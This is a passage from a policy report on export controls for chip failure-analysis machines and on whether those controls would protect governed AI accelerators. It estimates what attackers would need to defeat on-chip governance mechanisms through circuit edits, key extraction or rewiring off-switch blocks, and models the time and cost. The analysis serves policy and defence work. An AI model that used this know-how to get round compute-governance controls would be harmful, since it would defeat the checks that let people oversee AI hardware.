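BIS added three related entries along with the one for the microscope. The most useful against an attacker is 3D907, which covers software that extracts layout data from SEM images, aligns the layers, and produces either a multi-layer layout file or a netlist (a list of the circuit's components and their connections). BIS named GDSII, the industry's standard layout format, and gave OASIS as an equivalent.

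This control covers the step that turns chip images into a form an attacker can search, whichever microscope took them. But BIS's rules generally don't cover openly published software. Free tools for tracing chip images already exist, and Cellixsoft, a Beijing company, sells its own.

Entry 3D901 covers software for developing or producing the controlled SEMs, and 3E901 covers the technology, meaning the technical information needed to design or build them. Neither heading covers ordinary use of the microscopes. BIS's explanation of 3D901 also mentions operation and maintenance, which the heading leaves out. This difference would matter to a company that supplies software to keep the machines running.

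The same rule limits what companies may share with foreign employees. Under American law, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For the SEM technology and software in 3E901 and 3D901, and for 3D907, BIS requires a licence only if the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a country that the United States treats as a security concern or subjects to an arms embargo. China and Russia are in both groups.

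BIS also exempted foreign employees and contractors who worked for the company and had access to the technology on 6 September 2024. The exemption covers later versions of the same technology.

These rules apply to people who might learn to design or build a controlled microscope, not to people learning to use one. The know-how for FIBs and probing stations has the same weak anti-terrorism control as the machines. Under the list, an American university can therefore teach a Chinese student to operate a FIB without a licence. Years of practice on such machines help an attacker more than knowing how to build them.

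### Who needs a licence for the controlled SEM

An exporter needs a licence to send a 3B903 microscope to any country, as Morgan Lewis' *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains for the whole 900 series. BIS then treats applications differently according to the destination:

| Destination | How BIS reviews an application |
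|---|---|
| Country Group A:1, mostly close allies | Presumption of approval |
| Country Group D:1 or D:5, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |
| Everywhere else | Case by case, including the risk that the machine would add to the military potential of a D:1 or D:5 country |

An item can move without a licence to and among allies that have an equivalent control on it, under an exception called Implemented Export Controls (IEC). BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), last changed on 1 November of that year, lists Australia, Canada, France and Germany among the countries eligible for 3B903. BIS adds countries as they adopt matching controls. For additive manufacturing equipment, which has a separate entry in the same rule, it added Finland within two weeks and Norway within two months.

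The exception rewards governments that copy the American control and lets them decide whether to allow onward sales to China, so a German exporter still needs a German licence.

BIS left a few other exceptions available for certain temporary exports, replacement parts and servicing, some government uses, and operating technology and software updates. Each has its own conditions.

### Testing the other machines

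The strict entries in category 3B mostly cover machines that make chips. Entry 3B001 includes tools that steer a focused electron, ion or laser beam, but it lists them for making masks, the patterned plates that print circuits onto wafers (see the copy in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*). A FIB that rewires finished chips isn't a mask-making tool. Entry 3B002 covers test equipment, mainly for microwave devices. Entry 3B904, which the September 2024 rule created, covers wafer probers only if they work at extremely low temperatures, for quantum computing.

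Most failure-analysis equipment therefore ends up in 3B992. Its heading, which Standard Club, a ship insurer, reproduced in 2022, covers equipment for inspecting or testing electronic components that 3B002 leaves out. The long-standing text beneath it names two groups that matter here:

- **Ion beams.** The entry covers computer-controlled, multifunctional FIB systems specially designed for making, repairing, analysing the layout of, or testing masks or semiconductor devices. They must also steer the beam to within a micrometre or exceed a modest limit on the precision of their electronics. Any current circuit-edit machine passes easily.
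- **Beam probing.** The entry also covers laser systems, and low-energy electron-beam systems, that probe a powered chip without touching it. They need at least one further feature, such as test fixtures for analysing how a chip performs. A laser probing station of the kind used on advanced chips fits this description closely.

The only general reason for control in 3B992 is anti-terrorism, so under the list an American company can sell a circuit-edit FIB or a laser probing station to an ordinary Chinese buyer without a licence. This is the list's largest gap for governed chips, because these are the machines China seems least able to make itself.

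Classifying a dual-beam takes more judgement. A model sold to universities for studying steel and ceramics may not be "specially designed" for masks or chips, in which case it would be EAR99. The same instrument with circuit-edit gases and chip navigation software probably belongs in 3B992. Its SEM column would come under 3B903 only if it met all six conditions, which is very unlikely for a general-purpose dual-beam.

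Neither entry depends on the type of ion, so plasma and gallium FIBs are classified the same way. A nanoprober probably falls under the part of 3B992 that covers precise wafer probers, though a set of needle positioners sold separately could be EAR99. Transmission electron microscopes have no entry of their own.

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence for exports to Russia across the whole electronics category, including 3B992. BIS could also use this entry to restrict FIB sales to China by adding a new reason for control, without writing a new definition of a FIB.

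### Rules about the buyer and the use

An item without a list-based licence requirement can still need a licence because of who is buying it or what they will do with it. These end-user and end-use rules often cover EAR99 goods too, so they are the main American limit on FIBs and laser stations going to China.

The first applies to chip factories. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) kept and refined the end-use controls that the agency had introduced in October 2022 alongside the new equipment entries. An exporter needs a licence for any item under BIS's rules, including a microscope, if the exporter knows that the item is for developing or producing chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced ones. Logic chips count as advanced at roughly 16 or 14 nm and below. If the exporter doesn't know whether the facility makes advanced chips, the requirement still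 applies to equipment with a category 3B entry, including 3B992.

A FIB for SMIC's 7 nm lines would clearly need a licence. It is less clear whether a FIB for an independent laboratory would, because the rule depends on what happens at the facility. A firm such as Wintech Nano analyses chips but doesn't manufacture them, and a university that rents out a FIB does neither as its main business.

The Entity List names organisations that can't receive some or all American items without a licence. It has included the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs nuclear weapons, since 1997, Huawei since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. The licence requirement usually covers everything subject to BIS's rules, including EAR99 items, which aren't on the Commerce Control List. This strongly restricts sales to listed buyers, but many Chinese universities and commercial laboratories aren't on the list.

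BIS also restricts sales of items on a separate list, which includes 3B992, to military end users in China. The rule covers the armed forces, the national police and organisations whose work supports military uses. BIS publishes the names of some of these users, but exporters are responsible for recognising the rest.

American export rules don't automatically apply to machines made abroad. They generally cover one sold to China only if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value, or if a special rule applies. In December 2024 BIS created such a rule for many foreign-made chip tools going to certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other allies, but not Singapore or South Korea. A laser station from Semicaps, in Singapore, might therefore need an American licence for a sale where one from Hamamatsu, in Japan, would not.

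### The suspended Affiliates Rule

The Entity List restricts companies by name, so a separate subsidiary of a listed company can often buy what its parent can't. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50 per cent or more. According to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026), stakes are added together, so holdings of 30 and 20 per cent by two listed companies are enough. The rule also applies through chains of subsidiaries, and to companies owned by parties on the military end-user list or by some sanctioned parties.

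The affiliates rule is not in force because the United States suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. According to the National Law Review article, the new date matches the extended truce, so whether the rule takes effect may depend on trade diplomacy.

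Selling to a listed company's subsidiary can still be risky while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risk, points to BIS guidance that a sale to a front or agent for a listed company would probably still break the rules. But the exporter has to know or suspect that the buyer is a front. If the Affiliates Rule were in force, an exporter who knew that a listed party owned part of a laboratory but couldn't establish how much would need a licence to sell to it.

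An ownership rule would work poorly for universities, which usually have no shareholders, and would miss any laboratory that serves a listed chipmaker under contract but isn't owned by it. The rule would mainly stop chip companies from buying FIBs through their own subsidiaries.

### The November 2026 changes

BIS (2026) announced its most recent large rule on 15 November as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting round the chip controls by using data centres in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the items that the new data-centre control covers, which are the advanced accelerators in 3A090, the computers that contain them in 4A090, and related items, software and technology. Failure-analysis machines are not among these items. The rule also tightens the controls on chip foundries and packaging companies.

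The rule does set a precedent, because it regulates the use of a machine that stays in a third country. A data centre in Malaysia may now need a licence to give a Chinese company access to accelerators with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Reaching that threshold takes hundreds of advanced chips. No comparable rule covers renting time on a plasma FIB there. No change announced by early December 2026 appears to have moved FIBs, nanoprobers or laser probing stations out of the weak part of the list.

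### Allied lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international agreement on exports of goods with military uses. Its 42 members, including the United States, Japan, most EU countries, Britain and Russia, agree on a common list, which each applies through national law. All members must agree to any change, and this has been very hard to achieve since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In the September 2024 rule, BIS acknowledged that the members had not adopted the new controls and said the United States would seek to add them.

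The common list was once broader on ion beams. Britain's 1994 version, in *3B Test, Inspection and Production Equipment*, covered equipment using a focused electron, ion or laser beam for mask making or "semiconductor device processing", if the spot was smaller than 0.2 micrometres. A circuit-edit FIB could plausibly have come under that wording, because it processes a finished device and a modern gallium spot is about 80 times smaller than the limit. Today's list mentions ion beams only for mask making, and its clause on writing patterns directly onto devices covers only electron beams.

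Because Wassenaar members couldn't agree, the allies acted separately. Britain added new chip and quantum controls in April 2024, including one on SEMs for imaging chips. Japan added such SEMs in September 2024, which matters because Hitachi and JEOL are two of the largest makers. The EU added them for all its members in November 2025, although France and Germany already had national controls. These entries closely follow the American one, so they have the same gaps. For example, a Japanese company can sell an excellent SEM outside the control if the SEM has no laser-measured stage.

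The Netherlands has gone further on chipmaking machines, controlling advanced lithography and, since April 2025, certain measuring and inspection equipment. These rules cover tools that factories use during production, not the TEMs and dual-beams in a failure-analysis laboratory. That matters because Thermo Fisher's microscope business has a base in Eindhoven. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to bring allies' rules on chipmaking equipment and its servicing closer to the American ones.

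Allied governments also restrict some unlisted items based on their intended use. Under Article 4 of the EU's export regulation, an exporter may need a licence to send an unlisted item meant for military use to a country under an arms embargo. This includes test and analytical equipment for developing or producing military goods. A commercial AI accelerator isn't a military good, so using such equipment to attack its governance function wouldn't normally fall under this rule. Britain and Japan have similar provisions.

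The table shows whether control lists require a licence, as of December 2026, for exports to a civilian buyer in China that isn't covered by any end-user or end-use rule. "No" means that the control list alone doesn't require a licence.

| Machine | United States | Wassenaar list | Japan | EU, including the Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEM meeting all six conditions | Yes, 3B903, with a presumption of denial | No | Yes, since 2024 | Yes, since 2025 across the EU | Yes, since 2024 |
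| Any other SEM | No | No | No | No | No |
| TEM | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gallium dual-beam | No, 3B992 or EAR99 | No | No | No | No |
| Plasma FIB | No, 3B992 or EAR99 | No | No | No | No |
| Circuit-edit FIB | No, 3B992 | No | No | No | No |
| Nanoprober | No, probably 3B992 | No | No | No | No |
| Laser probing station | No, 3B992 | No | No | No | No |

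## Could withdrawing service, parts or software disable machines already sold?

Withdrawing service, spare parts and software would probably not quickly disable machines already sold. A gallium FIB whose owner has no spare ion sources would stop cutting within about six months, but an owner who stocked up first could probably run it for several years. Controls on sales don't affect the several hundred dual-beams that Chinese laboratories probably already own, so withdrawing this support is the main way a foreign government could reduce the number still working.

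### What wears out

Thermo Fisher quotes a life of 1,000 hours for the gallium source in its Centrios, so a laboratory that runs the machine for 2,000 hours a year uses two sources a year. The source is one of the simpler parts to copy, and China refines nearly all the world's gallium.

The electron column of a good SEM or dual-beam usually has a Schottky emitter, a heated tungsten needle with a coating that helps electrons escape, which stays on day and night. These emitters are harder to make than gallium sources, and only a few companies sell them, mainly in Japan and the United States. The ion source of a plasma FIB has no needle to wear out, though its ions still erode the parts around it.

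Only the gallium figure in the table is a manufacturer's. The others are rough figures for parts of that type.

| Part | Typical life | Who could replace or repair it without the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium source | 1,000 hours | Specialist source makers; probably Chinese firms |
| Apertures that shape the ion beam | Weeks to months | Suppliers of precision parts |
| Schottky emitter | One to two years, running continuously | A few emitter makers |
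| Gases for cutting and depositing | Months to a year | Chemical suppliers, except for proprietary mixtures |
| Vacuum pumps | Several years between overhauls | Pump makers, including Chinese ones |
| Lasers and infrared cameras | Many years | Optics firms, with some adaptation |
| High-voltage supplies and control boards | Unpredictable | Dealers in used machines; skilled electronics repairers |

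Operators do the daily alignment and focusing, while the maker's engineers handle deeper calibration, often through a service mode that the customer can't open. On a laser station, the solid immersion lens also needs care because it presses against the silicon and can scratch.

### How long a machine would run

A laboratory could cover ten years of gallium with 20 sources, if they keep well in storage. After that, the life of the machine depends on faults that only the maker can fix, such as a dead control board with no published circuit diagram. Nobody seems to have published how often these happen. If each machine suffered one every four years on average, at random, the share still running after t years would be:

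S = e^(−t / 4)

About 61 per cent of the machines would still work after two years and 29 per cent after five. The five-year figure would be 54 per cent if such faults came every eight years on average, and 8 per cent if they came every two. Owners could keep more machines working by taking parts from broken ones.

If China has 300 dual-beams, 86 would still work after five years on the middle assumption, about twice the number needed for 10,000 one-day edits a year. Most would be shared university instruments, so a cut-off could still make large-scale, per-chip attacks much slower. It would be far less effective against a class break, which may need only one machine. An owner with five circuit-edit machines would have an 82 per cent chance of keeping at least one running for five years.

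Supporters of a service cut-off expect faster results with lithography machines. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, claims that a cut-off could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts think the affected tools would be inoperable within one year. Those machines run around the clock, and their Dutch and Japanese makers keep full-time staff at the factories to maintain them. A FIB is used much less, and an attacker can wait three weeks for a pump, whereas a chip factory loses money every hour a machine is down.

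### Software and remote locks

A maker could also disable a machine through its software. In 2022 a dealer for an American tractor maker remotely locked farm machinery that Russian troops had taken from Ukraine. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch lithography company, could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

Withdrawing software would be a poor way to disable failure-analysis machines. Most run from a computer beside the instrument, and laboratories that handle confidential chips have good reason to keep that computer off the internet. A permanent licence key keeps working offline. Withholding updates would deny the owner new features and better automation, but the machine would remain as capable as when it was delivered, which is enough to attack chips already on sale.

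Makers could sell future machines with keys that expire unless renewed. The owner of such a machine would have the same reasons to tamper with it as the owner of a governed chip has to tamper with the chip, and would also have the laboratory equipment to do it.

American rules barely touch this software at present. Entry 3D901 concerns only the laser-guided SEMs in 3B903.

### Who else can repair them

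Independent companies already service older FIBs and SEMs, and dealers sell used machines whole or for parts. Both are least able to help with the newest models, because few spares are in circulation and the maker controls the diagnostic software. American dealers must also follow US export rules, which still apply to an American machine after it is resold.

Chinese owners may be able to hire service engineers locally. ChinaTalk points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, hire field engineers in China and often use subcontractors there. If the companies left, chipmakers could offer these people higher salaries to keep fixing the machines. Major microscope makers also have service offices in China, so FIB owners could do the same.

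Parts are the harder problem. According to ChinaTalk, unauthorised vendors are common in the semiconductor industry and sometimes work from leaked designs. The market for FIB parts is much smaller, so these vendors have less reason to copy them. Chinese companies that already build SEMs and gallium dual-beams must make or buy sources, emitters and high-voltage supplies, and they could sell these parts to owners of foreign machines. None is known to supply parts for a foreign circuit-edit FIB.

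### Chinese factories after October 2022

The US rules of October 2022 required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at Chinese facilities. Within days, the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials withdrew staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

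The factories kept working after the American engineers left. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm-class processor made by SMIC, and YMTC has since brought out denser memory chips. But only the Americans had left, and ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron could go on servicing tools in Chinese factories known to make advanced chips. This shows that withdrawing one country's engineers isn't enough when others stay, but it is weak evidence that a complete cut-off would fail.

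### Russia since 2022

Russia is closer to being fully cut off. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the EU and Japan restricted a wide range of technology exports to it, and the EU also bans technical help with the goods it restricts. Major Western and Japanese instrument makers stopped or reduced their business there.

There seems to be no public count of failed microscopes in Russia. Russian scientists have complained of high prices and long waits for parts, but many of their complaints concern laboratory supplies in general. In 2022 Russia legalised imports of branded goods without the brand owner's consent, which gave traders in third countries a way to supply parts.

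Aviation offers better evidence. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and support to Russian airlines in March 2022, but the airlines kept most of their Western aircraft flying by importing parts through intermediaries and taking others from grounded planes. They had a large fleet to strip for parts and a government determined to keep them flying. A university with one dual-beam microscope has no spare machines to strip and no such government backing, though a weapons laboratory probably has the backing.

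### Penalties for unlicensed service

General Prohibition Ten of the US export rules bars anyone from knowingly servicing an item that reached its owner in breach of those rules. Breaching the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison. The owner of KanRus Trading, a Kansas company that supplied and repaired aircraft electronics for Russian customers, pleaded guilty to export offences in December 2023. No comparable American case involving a FIB or SEM seems to be public.

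Such penalties deter large companies with American business. They have little hold over a Chinese engineer working for a Chinese owner.

### What the MATCH Act would do

American lawmakers from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. Its Senate sponsors complained in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that allied firms could sell tools and servicing that American firms could not. Under the bill, US officials would first negotiate with allies, then impose American rules on the allies' machines if the allies didn't adopt equivalent rules.

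The terms changed during the year. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced, with the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the U.S. House of Representatives in June.

| | Senate bill, April | House text, June |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match the rules | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
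| Service at covered facilities | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed, with no policy of refusal |
| Firms singled out | SMIC, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT | SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, if US end-user or end-use rules restricted them by January 2026 |
| Other covered facilities | Chinese advanced-chip factories, Chinese toolmakers, and partners of any covered firm | Advanced-chip factories in China and Chinese toolmakers |
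| Minimum equipment list | Chipmaking tools that already need a licence for a country of concern; several named types; entry 3B993 | Entries 3B001 and 3B002 and part of 3B993 |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

Both texts define servicing broadly, to include calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, in person or remotely, so advising a FIB operator by telephone could count.

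The softer treatment of service seems to have survived. Eastland reported in early December that toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted tools but wouldn't face an outright ban. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) still gave allies 150 days in late November, while *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (Hindustan Times) gave eight months, which fits the June text.

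The act was not yet law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it by November, though the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The final package also included it, along with the Chip Security Act, but was still unpublished and awaiting votes in early December.

Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands aimed to stop the act from passing, according to Zhang. A day later, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told Parliament that the United States shouldn't set export policy for Dutch companies. The Dutch government said it would ask Washington not to apply the restrictions if they became law, as EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reported. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič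 also wanted allies to agree on controls together. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor, refused to change it to protect European industry, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*.

### Would it reach failure-analysis laboratories?

Withdrawing service would affect machines already inside the covered facilities. The licence requirement for service there applies to any "applicable item", which includes foreign machines with any American content and machines containing chips that American technology presumably helped to make. A Hitachi SEM or a Hamamatsu laser station at SMIC would almost certainly qualify, whatever its classification.

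Outside those facilities, the machine's classification matters. Neither minimum list includes 3B992, the classification for most FIBs and laser probing stations. The Senate text could still cover them, because it includes chipmaking equipment that needs a licence for any country of concern, and 3B992 equipment already needs one for Russia. But this applies only if a failure-analysis FIB counts as "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", a term neither text defines. The June text dropped the licence clause. Officials could add circuit-edit FIBs or laser stations after their review, since China doesn't seem to make comparable ones in volume, but they would first have to decide that the machines are manufacturing equipment.

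The April Senate text would also have covered any organisation with a joint research or collaboration agreement with a covered firm. A university with a Huawei research agreement could have lost service on its plasma FIB. The June text has no such provision, so it probably wouldn't cover Westlake University or a commercial laboratory such as Wintech Nano. It probably wouldn't cover Huawei's own laboratories either, unless they belong to a facility that makes advanced chips, though the Entity List already restricts what Huawei can receive.

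Both versions cover Chinese toolmakers. If a FIB counts as manufacturing equipment, CIQTEK could lose service on any foreign microscopes it uses to develop its own.

### What using the lever would cost

The months between enactment and enforcement would give Chinese owners time to buy spares. Both texts call for officials who extend the deadline to explain how they are preventing stockpiling, but ion sources are much easier to hide than a lithography machine.

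Toolmakers would lose sales as well as service fees. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the ASML service revenue at risk at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, out of up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales at risk. China also adopted decrees this year under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions. A microscope maker could therefore be punished by the US for servicing a FIB in China, or by China for refusing to.

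A cut-off would also give Chinese buyers a strong reason to choose Chinese machines. The Hindustan Times article cites the broker Bernstein's estimate that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter this year. It also quotes a pseudonymous lithography veteran who expects a Chinese company to hire ASML's local staff and take apart the abandoned machines. Copying a circuit-edit FIB this way would be easier than copying a lithography machine, and a guaranteed home market would solve the problem of too few customers.

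Buyers elsewhere would also notice if Chinese laboratories lost support. A laboratory in India or Brazil that spends $1.8 million on a plasma FIB expects ten years of support, and might then ask for a stock of parts or a second supplier.

Makers also learn from service visits where a machine is, how many hours it has run and sometimes what its owner uses it for. A government that ended these visits would lose one of the few ways to find out whether a FIB in a private building is cutting test samples or accelerators.

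## Would export controls on these machines make governed chips harder to defeat?

Export controls on failure-analysis machines would do little to prevent a class break, but they could limit an attack that has to be repeated on every chip. Unlocking 100,000 chips one at a time could keep hundreds of machines busy for a year. The effect of the controls therefore depends mostly on how the chip is designed.

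### What proponents of governed chips say about strong attackers

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), acknowledged that companies don't typically design commercial chips to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to them. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate physical protection. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* gave the same range for protection against states. The range had not changed in two and a half years, so either firms have done little of the work or nobody has made a new estimate.

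A 2024 report from the research institute RAND found that the security features on Nvidia's H100 accelerator "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (quoted in Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would put a small, openly documented processor beside the accelerator, inside a protective enclosure, to check what the accelerator does. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set the goal of resisting tampering "even from state-level adversaries". *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) set a lower standard, under which the system is secure enough if getting round it costs most actors more than they would gain.

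Petrie and Aarne also distinguish covert attackers, who must hide what they do, from overt ones, who don't care who finds out. Visible evidence of tampering may be enough against covert attackers, but the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before an overt attacker gets through. Petrie and Aarne list failure-analysis tools among the means of attack, and say that the scale of a hardware attack depends on its success rate, the time and cost of each modification, and "equipment availability". Their mention of equipment availability is the nearest thing in this literature to an argument for controlling the machines.

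There appears to be no public proposal to control failure-analysis equipment in order to protect governed chips. CNAS recommended a government working group, export privileges for firms that build in security, and prizes for finding flaws. Ansari reviews 20 governance mechanisms, including controls on lithography machines, photomasks and wafers, but not on the tools for examining finished chips. The United States does control chip-imaging SEMs, but to stop competitors from copying designs.

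Ansari's analysis suggests one reason for the omission. He grants that states with failure-analysis laboratories can edit and probe chips, but calls doing this to thousands of chips "economically implausible". He gives no figures for time or cost to support that judgement, so it is worth checking.

### A simple cost model

The cost of an attack has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of chips:

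C = F + c × N

An attacker spends F once per chip design, on machines for research, staff, learning and ruined chips, and then a further c to unlock each chip. Unlocking N chips therefore costs F / N + c per chip, which the attacker compares with the value of an unlocked accelerator.

Machine time needs a separate calculation, because money doesn't help if nobody will sell the machines. If each chip takes h machine-hours and each machine runs H hours a year, unlocking N chips in a year takes this many machines:

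M = N × h / H

The two cases below use invented but plausible figures. They assume that an accelerator costs $30,000 and that the attacker wants 100,000 of them.

### Case one: a class break

Suppose an attacker buys one of each main machine for $6 million. Ten specialists working for two years at $200,000 a year each add $4 million, and the team ruins 50 accelerators worth $1.5 million. The fixed cost, F, is then $11.5 million. If the team extracts a shared key or finds a software flaw, the added cost per chip, c, is close to zero, and the attack costs about $115 per chip across 100,000 chips.

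If export controls forced the attacker to buy the machines from smugglers at three times the price, the machines would cost $18 million. The total would rise to $23.5 million, or $235 per chip. That would double the cost of the attack, but the extra $120 per chip is 0.4 per cent of the price of an accelerator.

The attacker might rent a machine instead of buying one. At the university rate quoted earlier, 2,000 hours on a FIB with an operator costs under $0.9 million, which is less than the cost of the staff or the ruined chips. The blogger struct (2024) called physical attacks "usually not insurmountable" for a state that can obtain many devices, and a few dozen may be enough for a class break.

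### Case two: an attack on every chip

If each chip instead needs 40 machine-hours of its own, 100,000 chips need 4 million hours. Finishing in one year would take about 570 machines running 7,000 hours each, or about 80 per cent of the time. At the 2,000 hours a year more typical of a laboratory instrument, it would take 2,000 machines.

At $1.8 million each, 570 machines cost about $1.03 billion. Servicing them at $65,000 each adds $37 million. If each machine needs an operator beside it and operators work 1,760 hours a year, the attacker also needs about 2,270 operators, who would cost $227 million at $100,000 each.

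| | Class break | 40 hours per chip, machines used for one year | 40 hours per chip, machines used for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per chip at normal machine prices | $115 | About $12,900 | About $3,700 |
| Cost per chip if machines cost three times as much | $235 | About $33,400 | About $5,700 |

The per-chip figures for case two leave out the initial research, which adds little, and the chips destroyed in failed attempts, which could add a lot. If one attempt in ten destroys the accelerator, those losses add $3,300 to the cost of each success.

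These figures don't support Ansari's judgement that such attacks are economically implausible, because a buyer who can't get unrestricted accelerators might well pay $3,700, or even $12,900, to unlock one. Tripling the price of the machines makes the attack pointless only for someone who wants 100,000 chips once. It adds about $2,000 per chip for a state that expects to unlock that many every year.

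Scarcity would therefore hinder a government attacker more than high prices would. A government can raise more money, but it can't buy 470 extra machines from makers who aren't allowed to sell them. The shortage of skilled people could matter just as much. Probably only hundreds of people in the world can edit chips below 10 nm, and this attack needs over 2,000 unless software automates most of the work.

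### How chip design changes the hours

The 40-hour figure assumes that a modest number of cuts will unlock the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design that would require thousands of cuts. Small security blocks spread across the accelerator would each control a minor but essential operation, such as routing data. Each block would have an allowance that falls with use, and would stop working when the allowance reaches zero unless it has received a new licence. Petrie estimates that each block would take under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about half a per cent of an H100-sized chip.

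The blocks check licences with a public key, which can't be used to forge licences, so the chip holds no secret that an attacker could read with a laser or a needle. The attacker has to rewire the blocks instead. Petrie writes that this would mean disabling most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

If an attack requires 5,000 edits at ten minutes each, one chip takes 833 hours. If 99.9 per cent of edits succeed and any failure ruins the chip, the chance that all 5,000 succeed is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent, so the attacker loses about 150 accelerators for each one unlocked. If 99.99 per cent of edits succeed, about 61 per cent of the chips survive.

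The table shows how many machines an attacker needs to finish in a year, at 7,000 hours each.

| Machine-hours per chip | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 11 | 114 |
| 40 | 6 | 57 | 571 |
| 833 | 119 | 1,190 | 11,900 |

For the bottom row, Ansari is right and export controls are almost unnecessary, because no country could assemble 11,900 FIBs. But nobody has built Petrie's blocks, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave room for the defences each block would need against power analysis and induced errors. If every block shares such a weakness, an attacker can defeat them without making the edits. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on one chip so that no single flaw defeats them all.

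Petrie's main hypothetical attacker is a clandestine project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If each chip takes 40 hours, the project needs 57 machines and could afford ten times that many. If each chip takes 833 hours, it needs 1,190 machines, which alone would cost over $2 billion.

### The case for controls

Thermo Fisher alone makes dedicated circuit-edit FIBs, the machines that matter most, so the US government could restrict them without any ally's help. But a skilled operator can do some of the same work on an ordinary dual-beam, which weakens the case for controls.

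Even leaky controls can delay an attack, which matters because accelerators age quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI development between 2.7 and 3.9 years after its successor comes out. A year's delay therefore uses up a quarter or more of that period. Delay is the one way controls could hinder a class break, since waiting a year costs the attacker far more than $120 per chip. But controls don't delay an attacker who owns a suitable machine or can rent one.

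Controls on chipmaking equipment are a precedent. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* says those controls have significantly set back China's AI chips, while the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, says large gaps in them have "meaningfully enabled" China's rapid progress. Both can be true, because a factory that needs hundreds of machines from dozens of firms is set back when a few are missing but keeps improving with the rest. An invasive attack needs far fewer kinds of machine, so gaps would weaken controls on failure-analysis tools more.

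Controls could also deny an adversary later generations of tools. A laboratory with a 2022 dual-beam system might be able to attack a 5 nm-class chip but not one with backside power, for which even the manufacturers are still developing failure-analysis methods. The laboratory could still attack older chips, so the benefit would come slowly, as governed chips moved to newer processes. It would also require every toolmaker's government to keep its controls in place for a decade, through changes of administration and trade truces. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule suggests this would be difficult.

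### The case against controls

The most obvious objection to export controls is that China already owns dual-beams, probably several hundred of them. A few would be enough for a class break, so controls could not prevent one. Controls could still limit the scale of attacks, because only a fraction of China's existing machines would be available for the work, too few for case two.

Renting abroad has the same limits. At $447 an hour for a FIB and operator, 4 million hours would cost $1.8 billion, or $17,900 per chip, and no group of shared facilities has that much free time. But a team that knows what to cut could easily rent 200 hours, and a control on sales wouldn't prevent it.

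Most buyers use these machines for work unrelated to governed chips. Universities use dual-beams to study steel and cut frozen cells, and Chinese companies that make ordinary chips need circuit edit and laser probing to debug them. A narrow control on dedicated circuit-edit machines and the best laser stations would spare the universities but still hurt the chip companies. BIS (2023) described its chip controls as focused on "force-multiplying technologies" while interfering with trade no more than necessary. Circuit-edit machines might meet that standard if governed chips became important to security, but nobody could show this before the chips exist.

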